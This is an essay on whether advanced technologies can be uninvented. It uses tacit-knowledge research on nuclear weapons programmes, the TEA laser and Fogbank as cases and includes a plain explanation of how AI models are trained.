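# Whether advanced AI know-how can be uninvented or forgotten

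## What would it mean to forget or uninvent a technology?

To uninvent a technology is to lose so much of the skill behind it that people could not reproduce it from the surviving records and would have to invent it again. The word comes up mostly in arguments about dangerous technologies, and nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Critics of disarmament say that nobody can uninvent the bomb, and people now say much the same about advanced artificial intelligence. Whether they are right depends on how much of a technology is preserved in documents and machines, how much only people know, and how quickly someone could replace what was lost.

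In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is permanent. He imagined a council that orders the destruction of every nuclear weapon. Hostile nations might rebuild their arsenals within months, so the council also destroys the weapons factories, and then the factories that equip them, which delays rearmament by a few decades at most. Burning the blueprints and manuals also fails in the end, since anyone who knows the physics can draw them again. Schell thought the physics would last because scientists, unlike poets, often produce the same work independently (historians call this multiple discovery), so a lost finding will probably turn up again. He granted that humanity has forgotten many things, but wrote that it does not know how to forget something on purpose.

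The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention and nobody can put one back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He worries that the urn holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Even if the survivors forgot this discovery, he argues, they would make it again once they returned to nuclear physics. However, he also allows that technological regress could close off a danger of this kind.

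Bostrom imagines a bomb so simple that anyone who hears one sentence of instructions can build it. Few real technologies are like that. Schell moves rather quickly from knowing the laws of physics to being able to build the weapon, and sociologists of science have attacked that step. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed nuclear weapons designers, called the conventional wisdom "largely wrong" in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995).

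### What people know and cannot write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in words or symbols and copied, as in papers, code and drawings. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could, so people pass it on through shared practice. Widely copied explicit knowledge is safe short of a social catastrophe, but skills fade without practice and can die with the last person who has them. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the example of shaping flint tools, a craft that industrial societies lost long ago. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered it, but they had to work it out afresh without adequate instructions, and there are limits to how far anyone can tell whether they strike the stone as their ancestors did.

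The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) starts with cycling and swimming. A person can cycle well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. People can also recognise an acquaintance's face, even though almost any description they gave of it would fit millions of strangers. Polanyi extends the point to professional training, where textbook lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learned at the bedside what those symptoms look like.

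Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over by an angle α should steer into a curve of radius *r* ∼ *v*²/α, where *v* is the bicycle's speed. No human rides by working this out, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, and the sociologist Harry Collins concluded from this that the skill is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that a machine somewhere else cannot change what a human cyclist knows. That seems right about the cyclist, but Collins's view is more useful for asking whether a skill could vanish, because a skill built into a machine could survive even if no living person had it.

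Collins had come to the subject by watching physicists fail to copy a laser. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to build the Transversely Excited Atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000 to build, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

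Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Collins twice heard of people who had tried to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they had failed.

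Some of this was rivalry. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough to prove you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on the shape of its electrodes as a set of equations and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

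Collins said that he had chosen a field that suited his argument, one so new that no physicist could have learned its tricks as a student, so his findings may not generalise far. He also notes in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser. He gives this as a reason not to rule out reinvention without any reference to the literature. The study is good evidence that documents leave out something essential, but much weaker evidence that a capable group could not find the missing part for itself, and the delays it records run to months.

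Decades later Collins decided that he had been lumping different things together. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational** knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or it has not occurred to them that the other person needs telling.
- **Somatic** knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a society. A summary of Collins's book on the subject at Chicago Reference gives the rules of language as an example, along with whatever lets a cyclist get through traffic.

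Iran's uranium programme is a clear example of the relational kind. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian centrifuges kept going out of balance and destroying themselves, although the engineers had plenty of information on how to make them. The technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, a trace of sweat is enough to wreck the machine. One sentence telling them to wear gloves would have prevented the failures. Without it, they found the answer by trial and error, which probably took weeks.

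Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that collective knowledge will resist this for the foreseeable future. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational, he says, which makes his most famous example less alarming than it first looks, because a patient interviewer could have written much of it down. The collective kind is the most disputed. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand one another can explain the same things without it. On either view, the ability depends on people living and working among others who have it, and it is at risk once they stop.

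### Three outcomes and one measure

People use "forgetting" a technology for at least three different situations. One is abandonment, which is common and happens when people stop making something but keep the ability to make it. For decades, most televisions had a cathode-ray tube, a heavy glass vessel in which a beam of electrons swept across a coating and made it glow. Manufacturers dropped the tubes once flat screens were good and cheap, but the ability to make them survived in retired engineers, patents and old equipment. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* cites Project Orion, a plan to drive a rocket with a series of nuclear explosions, as an idea that people gave up without having to forget it.

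Now suppose another forty years go by. The engineers have died and the glassworks have been scrapped, but the patents and textbooks are still in libraries. A company that wanted to make picture tubes again would know what they were and why they worked. It would still need some years to learn how to form and seal the glass, how to lay down an even coating, and many other things that nobody had thought worth recording. If it had to rediscover these methods because the records did not contain them, the picture tube would have been uninvented in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense.

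Total loss is much harder to reach. It would mean that nobody could build a picture tube with any amount of money or time, so people would also have to lose the physics of electrons and the ability to rediscover it.

Much of the disagreement over permanence comes from confusing the last two cases. Schell argues persuasively that nuclear weapons cannot be entirely lost while knowledge of physics survives. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not deny this, but they say that recovering the bomb would require something like the original work of inventing it. They differ over how long recovery would take. Schell proposed a companion to the doomsday clock that would show how long states would need to put warheads back on their launchers if they had removed them, or to manufacture new ones if they had destroyed them.

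This report uses "rebuild time" to mean how long a competent, funded group would need to restore a lost capability from what remains. Rebuild time matters in practice because some strategists hope that disarmed states could deter one another by their ability to rearm. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle?*, warns that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be terribly hard. Abandonment alone doesn't determine rebuild time, which may be a week or thirty years and tends to grow as people retire and plants close.

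How long it takes to rebuild a lost technology depends on several things. Surviving records help, within the limits that Collins found. Surviving people help more, at least if they have done the work themselves; his experienced builders needed days where newcomers lost months. Equipment matters partly because it can hold information that nobody knows. In the early TEA lasers, one electrical lead had to be short, and builders got it right by copying existing machines without knowing that it mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge, but a group with no machine to copy would be worse off without it. Rebuilding also requires materials and organisations that can handle them. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, processing plants, money, and institutions that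 can manage a large construction project.

The remaining item is knowledge of feasibility, which means knowing that something can be done without knowing how. The Canadians built their laser despite assurances that the principle could not possibly work. Most British physicists learned that it did work from a short note in *New Scientist*. Nobody could have built a laser from that note, but laboratories now knew that the effort was worth making. This knowledge is very hard to destroy because one sentence is enough to pass it on and a single surviving example of the technology proves it.

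### How people make an AI model

Rebuild time applies to AI as well, but AI has its own list of ingredients. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It turns text, images or other data into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A large model has hundreds of billions or more, and they start out random, so at first the output is nonsense.

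Training finds useful values for a model's weights. For a language model, developers first collect an enormous quantity of text and computer code, filter out low-quality material and cut the rest into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts each token from those before it. A program measures how far off the prediction was, calculates whether a slight increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks such as mathematics problems and adjust its weights to favour whatever succeeded. They can also pass on some of one model's abilities to another by training the second on the first's outputs, which is called distillation.

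All that arithmetic takes compute, the field's word for computing power. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, in a building with enough electricity and cooling for them. The code that runs on the chips has to define the function, split the work between them and recover when some of them fail.

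People, with AI systems now doing part of the work, decide which data to use and in what proportions, how big to make the model, how much to adjust it at each step, and what order the training stages should come in. The full set of these choices is the training recipe. Staff test recipes on small models first, because a mistake in a full-sized run is expensive. During the full run, they watch for signs of trouble and decide whether to continue or go back to an earlier point. Parts of a recipe are in published papers, parts are in a company's private code and notes, and some of it may not be written down anywhere.

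Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In this respect weights are like explicit knowledge, but nobody can read them as they would a manual and learn how to do what the model does or how to train another. A society could therefore lose the ability to make new models but keep using old ones for as long as it had the files and working chips to run them on.

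## What did the study of nuclear weapons design find?

MacKenzie and Spinardi set out their full argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a month before the newspaper article. They wrote that if designers stop designing and nobody trains under them, people will have uninvented nuclear weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense". They had in mind a gap of perhaps two generations and saw no reason in principle why recreating a lost skill should be easier than creating it the first time.

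Between 1989 and 1991 the researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, almost all from Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Neither researcher had a security clearance, so they asked about the process of designing a weapon rather than about the designs themselves. They started with well-known staff and worked outwards, which tilted the sample towards senior people. They also used published histories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and what little historians knew about some later programmes.

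### The Manhattan Project was harder than its physicists expected

Many of the physicists who began the Manhattan Project thought the hard part would be producing enough uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because putting the bomb together would be too easy. They had some grounds for confidence, since the five lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave the laboratory's first recruits in April 1943 already contained the basic idea of how an atomic bomb would work.

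A year earlier Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, had guessed that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but the practical work was also much harder than expected. One of the two bomb designs used a gun to fire one piece of nuclear material into another, and the physicists had assumed that they could buy the gun from the army or navy. Neither made anything suitable, so Los Alamos had to design most of it. Then in 1944 the physicists discovered that plutonium made in reactors would probably go off too early in a gun. They turned to implosion, in which explosives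 squeeze the material from all sides. This depended on how fluids and shock waves behave, which was outside nuclear physics. Their early work on it was too mathematical, and they got much of the physical intuition they lacked from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist.

All this is good evidence that people cannot build a bomb from nuclear physics alone, but weaker evidence that the other knowledge they need is tacit. The trouble with plutonium came from a property that nobody had measured properly, and the measurement could be written down once someone had made it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the rest of the missing knowledge might also have been explicit, of the kind found in metallurgy and engineering textbooks. They doubt it, but only tentatively, because the historians they relied on had not set out to answer that question.

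### Designers did not think their computer programs were enough

By the 1980s weapons designers were using large computer programs, which they call codes, to simulate nuclear explosions. A modern American code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The designers had tried harder than most professions to write down what they knew, and they had the world's fastest computers, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that every code was an approximation. One said that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them". They adjusted the codes to agree with past tests, and sometimes a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25 percent of it.

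The designers said they made up the difference with judgement, meaning a feel for which parts of a code to trust and for how much it mattered if a material aged or a factory made something slightly differently. New designers learned this by working alongside older ones, and senior colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

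Interviewees thought that a physicist from a related field needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be properly trained. There were therefore never many designers. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. MacKenzie and Spinardi say in their newspaper article that fully experienced designers numbered no more than a few dozen, and that retirements were reducing the number quickly.

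Manufacturing also depended on judgement. A nuclear weapon has thousands of parts, and some get scratched on the way to assembly. It would have cost far too much to scrap or fully test every damaged part, so the factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

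Some of this testimony is suspect because it came out of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people who want to keep testing have an interest in saying that computers cannot replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. The computer specialists did not argue that the codes were enough either, although they might have gained from saying so. That seems a fair answer to the concern about self-interest.

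But another problem remains, which the study also raises. Nearly all these people had spent their careers on compact, very efficient weapons, designed close to the point where small changes make them fail. Bulkier, simpler bombs are less sensitive to such changes, and somebody who wanted only that kind of bomb might need much less judgement.

### Later programmes repeated much of the work

If physics and drawings were enough, a country with both should have found the bomb fairly easy to build once it had the nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at how long each country took. The dates in the table are theirs, and some are approximate. Historians disagree about whether the first Soviet and British hydrogen bombs count as true hydrogen bombs.

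| Country | Programme began | First atomic explosion | First hydrogen bomb explosion | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | Drawing and description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | Very little, from Soviet advisers |

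The Soviet Union had the best documents. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki two months later. The Soviet team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Even with Stalin's full backing, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the first design laboratory, officials questioned the number, but he eventually needed many times more. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had saved little experimental work because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

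Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the Americans ended cooperation in 1946, some of these scientists helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work". It mostly did not, because no member of the group had seen every part of the project, and knowing what a finished component should be like was not enough to make one.

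Britain took five years to build its bomb, from 1947 to 1952. Early plans called for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British also changed the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb, so the result was not really a copy.

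Livermore opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but its first two tests, in 1953, failed. After one of them, the tower that had held the bomb was still standing. Dennis takes this as a sign that documents are worth little without experience. However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its failures are poor evidence that copying is hard. The foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded with their first test, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against any strong version of their argument.

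Pakistan may be the most useful case. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had successfully exploded in 1966, and Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". One of the study's sources questioned this account, and the study could not settle the matter. Dennis cites later news reports that in 1982 China handed over enough enriched uranium for two bombs along with the blueprints, and he thinks the gift did very little to speed Pakistan up. If those reports are right, a shortage of nuclear material cannot fully explain the delay.

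Iraq tried to buy what it lacked for its nuclear weapons programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s and had plenty of money. It bought specialised equipment from companies in several Western countries, as well as computer programs. International inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. They found at least five weapon designs, which an American designer judged to be "all primitive" although each improved on the one before. Iraq had no final design. One analysis called the lack of skilled people Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". Another obstacle was that Israel had bombed a reactor in 1981 that Iraq may have intended as its source of plutonium, which left Iraq with a harder method of making nuclear material.

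That difficulty affects nearly the whole comparison. Every programme except Livermore's had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so nobody can say how long design alone would have taken. Countries also differed in money, urgency and the number of engineers available. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb.

Having to do the work again would probably not mean losing the bomb for good. The original invention took only three years, though with enormous resources, and China repeated the work in about nine years while it was still a poor country.

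Hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic bomb to set off a second and much larger explosion, spread faster than atomic bombs. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, whereas the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight years. Part of the American delay came from political opposition and doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Even so, the authors conclude that tacit knowledge probably matters more for a country's first atomic bomb than for anything after it.

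### Why a lost bomb would be easier to build the second time

A gap in weapons work would not destroy the knowledge that a bomb is feasible. Before 1945, physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union were less confident than the British and Americans that anyone could build one, and the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that it was worth the money. After Hiroshima settled the question, the Soviet Union went from a modest research effort to a top-priority programme within the year. In *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, Burr (2003) recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was simply "that the thing went off". Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that they could build a bomb too.

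Later programmes also knew which materials and general designs had worked. The Americans had followed several routes at once in case some failed, and their successors could save a great deal by choosing one. MacKenzie and Spinardi found it hard to imagine that people would stop believing nuclear weapons are possible, and they thought this belief alone made reinvention more likely.

Many of the skills also exist outside weapons laboratories. People who run nuclear power stations know how to handle and machine nuclear materials, and some engineers in mining and conventional arms know how to shape an explosion. The authors expected experience with reactor design to help a good deal, but were puzzled to find no evidence in the histories that it had. Dennis thinks India and Israel did apply knowledge from their civilian programmes to weapons.

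Some skills get built into equipment that anyone can buy. For one calculation at Los Alamos, a group of women spent weeks doing arithmetic on hand-operated machines. By the 1990s an ordinary commercial computer could do this sort of work. Dennis gives an example from biology, the polymerase chain reaction, which makes many copies of a piece of DNA. At first, laboratories needed a technician with "golden hands" to use it. Manufacturers then built the procedure into a machine, and newcomers now only have to learn to use the machine. Such equipment reduces the skill a new programme has to develop, although Iraq's experience suggests that buyers still need people who know how to use it. The reduction also depends on somebody continuing to make the equipment.

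The last reservation is about crude weapons. All the known programmes, with the possible exception of South Africa's, were meant to produce a modern arsenal, and the first bomb was a step towards it. A government or terrorist group that already had nuclear material might settle for a much cruder bomb. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued that building one would take only easily obtained equipment and knowledge. Other experts disagreed, and Taylor later co-wrote an analysis that put much more emphasis on the skills such a group would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that the later analysis was closer to the truth, but they did not think anyone could rule out that a crude bomb could be built with little skill.

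They conclude that the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction in a physical system, "slowing things down" and perhaps making an unstable situation a little more stable. They expect that rebuilding an arsenal after a long enough gap would take "quite considerable" effort, even for people with detailed records of how it was done before. If a country also had to make new nuclear material, others might well notice in time to react. They do not say that rebuilding would be impossible, and they think lasting disarmament would also require that nuclear materials be controlled and that states no longer want the weapons.

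### Three physicists design a bomb from public sources

Thirty years earlier, Livermore had run an experiment that at first seems to contradict this. In May 1964, the laboratory began testing whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a credible one from public sources. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the officials' term for whichever state might get the bomb next. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) gives the rules and the outcome, with most of the technical content blacked out.

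Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started the project half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and as far as Selden could remember, he had never heard of implosion. They could read anything unclassified, but they had to ask in writing for computing help or the results of imaginary experiments. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that obtained the documents, explains that the laboratory wanted to prevent its weapons designers from giving away answers through facial expressions such as raised eyebrows.

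The physicists submitted their final design in September 1966 and a full draft of their report in December. The whole project took three person-years. They had chosen an implosion design over a gun-type design, partly because they found it a more interesting problem.

It is not certain that the bomb would have worked. Decades later, Dobson remembered a senior Livermore designer saying that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also calls the design workable. The two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design were less sure, at least in the uncensored parts of their critique, which Frank includes. They wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and that confidence in the expected size of the explosion "is unwarranted".

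The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concludes that there is no public evidence that the design was either a success or a flop. He suspects it would have produced a few kilotons at most, but calls this only a hunch. The officials who called it a success had access to calculations Wellerstein has not seen, so their opinion should carry some weight. Still, nobody built the bomb, and the remark about Hiroshima is one man's memory of a conversation.

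The larger limitation is that the rules told the physicists to assume any material could be made into any shape. This removed all the problems of manufacturing and buying parts, which had filled Los Alamos with engineers and delayed the Soviet and British copies. The team did not have to produce any plutonium either. A separate estimate in the same report put the price of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, with several hundred staff to run them. The experiment excluded most of the practical know-how from the start, so Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes too far in concluding that nuclear material was the limiting factor and scientific know-how was not.

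The study does support something like Oppenheimer's 1942 guess that a handful of good physicists could solve the theoretical problems. When an audience member at one of the later briefings asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, the laboratory's representative thought not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research to read, some of it from the American government's programme to spread civilian nuclear energy.

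In other ways they were worse off than a real team. They could not discuss their ideas with other specialists or learn from building a real device and preparing it for a test. Like the founders of Los Alamos, they also underestimated how long the work would take. When they expected to finish in a month or two, they still had about a year of work left.

The experiment therefore makes it hard to believe that the theoretical part of weapons design could be lost while the open literature survives and well-trained physicists can read it. It has little bearing on MacKenzie and Spinardi's claims about making the weapon.

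### How much difference the missing skill makes

Dennis, writing in a CIA journal in 2013, reviewed much of the same history and called missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. He thinks this delay helps governments trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by giving diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

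Dennis is sceptical of shortcuts. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya everything it needed to make nuclear weapons, but Dennis could not see who in Libya could have used it. Hiring people is a better way to get skill, and he believed, from reports in 2011, that Iran had done this by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist. He also thinks it is very difficult to stop a country that has enough time and money, a civilian nuclear industry and a firm decision to build the bomb, and gives North Korea as the example.

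Dennis was writing about a world where experienced designers still work somewhere and a few may be for hire. After the two-generation gap that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined, none would be left. A new programme would be in much the same position as Khariton's in 1945, with a good description of the bomb but no experienced designers to consult.

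## What happened to nuclear weapons skills after testing stopped?

The United States held its last nuclear test, Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. It was the country's 1,054th, according to *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021). American designers have now worked for 34 years without the explosions their predecessors used to check their judgement. This period is therefore the closest thing there is to a trial of MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 prediction.

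The prediction was that nuclear weapons skills would be lost if design work and training ended. The United States stopped only the testing, so its experience is not a very clean trial of that prediction. The laboratories stayed open, kept hiring and eventually got larger budgets. If American skills survived under these conditions, that would not refute the prediction, but if they disappeared anyway, that would strongly support it.

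### How many people remember a test

The laboratories were losing designers even before the last test. *Stewards of the Apocalypse* (2016), by the campaign group Los Alamos Study Group, puts the loss at about a third between 1989 and 1994. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, a *Wall Street Journal* article from about 2000, reports that about 50 people in the country could design a weapon and also remembered the last-minute adjustments that had made tests succeed. Half of the Los Alamos designers with this experience were in their mid-fifties and likely to retire within four years. John Richter, who had already left, was credited with 42 tested warheads, compared with 45 for China's entire programme.

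By about 2012 the number was "somewhere in the mid- to low teens", according to Thomas D'Agostino, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons. Brannen's *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking* also reports a forecast that every scientist who had both designed and tested weapons would be retired in about five years.

Nobody seems to have published a later count. If the forecast was right, the number reached zero around 2017. A few people from the testing years may still be working, though, since somebody who joined at 25 in 1992 would now be 59. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Nevada issue* (2025) profiles one employee, Tom Sandoval, who had supported experiments in Nevada for more than four decades. However, he worked on the experiments in the field, while D'Agostino was counting scientists.

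There is no shortage of staff in general. John Scott, who leads the Los Alamos division that designs and assesses weapons, said it had 220 people in August 2024 (*John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs in*, 2024). His figure covers the whole division, so it cannot be compared with the few dozen good designers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study. Scott himself started at Los Alamos in 1998, after testing had ended.

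Running a test is a separate skill from designing a weapon. It requires preparing a shaft or tunnel that will hold in the radioactive gas, and building instruments that can record what happens in fractions of a microsecond. A directive that President Clinton signed in 1993 requires the United States to be able to test again within two to three years of an order. In *Ready, Set, Getting to Go*, written during an Air Force fellowship at Los Alamos, Steeves (2020) found considerable uncertainty about how quickly, "or even if", the country could do this. Steeves called the people who know how to run tests an endangered species, and relied heavily on retired experts who were still trying to teach their successors.

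### Training designers without tests

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the scientists at its laboratory. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study, about 2015), he argues that a nuclear test also tested the people who had designed the weapon. Newcomers trained by working on tests, and the results helped determine whose judgement the laboratory trusted.

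Richter's memories fit this account. He told Fialka that he learned by working for one or two experienced designers "until you didn't need them anymore". His first test came in 1962, when he was 29. Several of his later bombs fizzled, and he thought he had sometimes learned more from those than from the ones that worked.

After testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories needed another way to find out which scientists were wrong. The government set up the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which cost $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion by the time of Gusterson's essay. It paid for supercomputers to simulate explosions and for new experimental machines, including the National Ignition Facility, an enormous laser at Livermore. It also paid for subcritical experiments, in which scientists use explosives on plutonium underground in Nevada but stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.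 Gusterson thinks this work gave Livermore new forms of apprenticeship and new ways to rank its experts.

It is harder to establish whether the new apprenticeship teaches the same judgement. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a simulation code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of their own good judgement. Don Haynes, who coordinates Los Alamos National Laboratory's work in Nevada, wrote in the laboratory's magazine in 2025 that he had learned first-hand how easily the codes give incorrect results, and that good experimental data are the best protection.

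Managers of Livermore's fusion laser had predicted that by late 2012 it would reach ignition, the point where a fusion experiment gives out more energy than the laser puts in. It did not, and a government report that year found that its shots were producing less energy than the codes predicted. In this case, experiments exposed an error in the specialists' expectations without anyone setting off a bomb, and the specialists kept working until they reached ignition a decade later. However, a fusion capsule is not a warhead, and nobody has made an equivalent check on a complete weapon since 1992.

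Los Alamos also started Titans, a three-year course for new designers. Every two years it admitted about a dozen people who already had a security clearance and a doctorate in physics or a related science. The laboratory brought Richter back from retirement to lecture and to write one of the textbooks. It asked the students to study the changes he had made to weapons by trial and error, work out why those changes had worked, and express the reasons as equations. Richter did not think the students could do this completely, and he called the idea of a computer code with all the secrets in it "bull".

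The director of the laboratory's simulation programme told Fialka that people had changed designs in a hurry before tests, without writing down what they did or updating the drawings. This left some of the gaps in the records. In Collins's terms, the missing information was relational knowledge, which somebody could have recorded but didn't.

The laboratories have since tried to collect the knowledge they missed. In a chapter of Roberts (2025), *From Stewardship to Transformation*, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, describes mentoring, recorded interviews with retiring staff and case studies of old programmes. Staff have also digitised large historical archives, and Budil hopes AI tools trained on them could act as a "digital expert" for new employees, though this work was at an early stage. By Budil's account, most of the process was still paper-based. Los Alamos National Laboratory devoted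 a whole issue of its magazine, *The knowledge issue* (2026), to capturing and preserving information.

Buffett (2013), however, concluded in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, a student paper at the Air War College, that neither Livermore's working environment nor its data management system did much to pass on tacit knowledge. Buffett warned that the country might forget how to make nuclear weapons before it decided to give them up, but went too far in claiming that the government had not recognised the problem at all, since Los Alamos had been running a course to deal with it for more than a decade.

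### Fogbank and the plutonium pits

The clearest losses were in manufacturing, because workers cannot practise their skills once their factory has closed, whereas designers can still use their judgement in simulations and experiments.

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, last made it in the 1980s. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank but no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The auditors put the cost overrun at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

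Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had worked partly because of something whose importance its operators had never recognised. Modern workers who followed the old method could not make the product correctly until they discovered what was missing. The builders of the early TEA lasers had similarly not recognised the importance of their short electrical lead, but they had working lasers to copy, whereas the Oak Ridge staff had finished material from old warheads but no working production line.

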